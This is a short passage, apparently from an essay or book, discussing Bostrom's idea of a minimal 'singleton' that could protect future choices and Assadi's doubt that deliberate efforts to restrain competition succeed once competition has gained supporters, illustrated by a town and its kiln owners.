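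Bostrom's singleton could be similarly limited. He thinks it might be a minimal structure that barely disrupted its inhabitants' lives and allowed experiments, because it could intervene later if one threatened its constitution. Such a structure might protect the ability to choose a future without imposing one. It would still need enough power to stop a determined competitor, and an oppressive government could use that power too.

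Assadi raises a more basic doubt about all such plans, which is that a deliberate attempt to restrain competition may fail if competition usually matters more than deliberate decisions. Such an attempt would be most likely to succeed before competition had created its own supporters. The town could have passed its rules more easily in year zero, when hardly anyone wanted a factory, than in year thirty, when kiln owners sat on the council.
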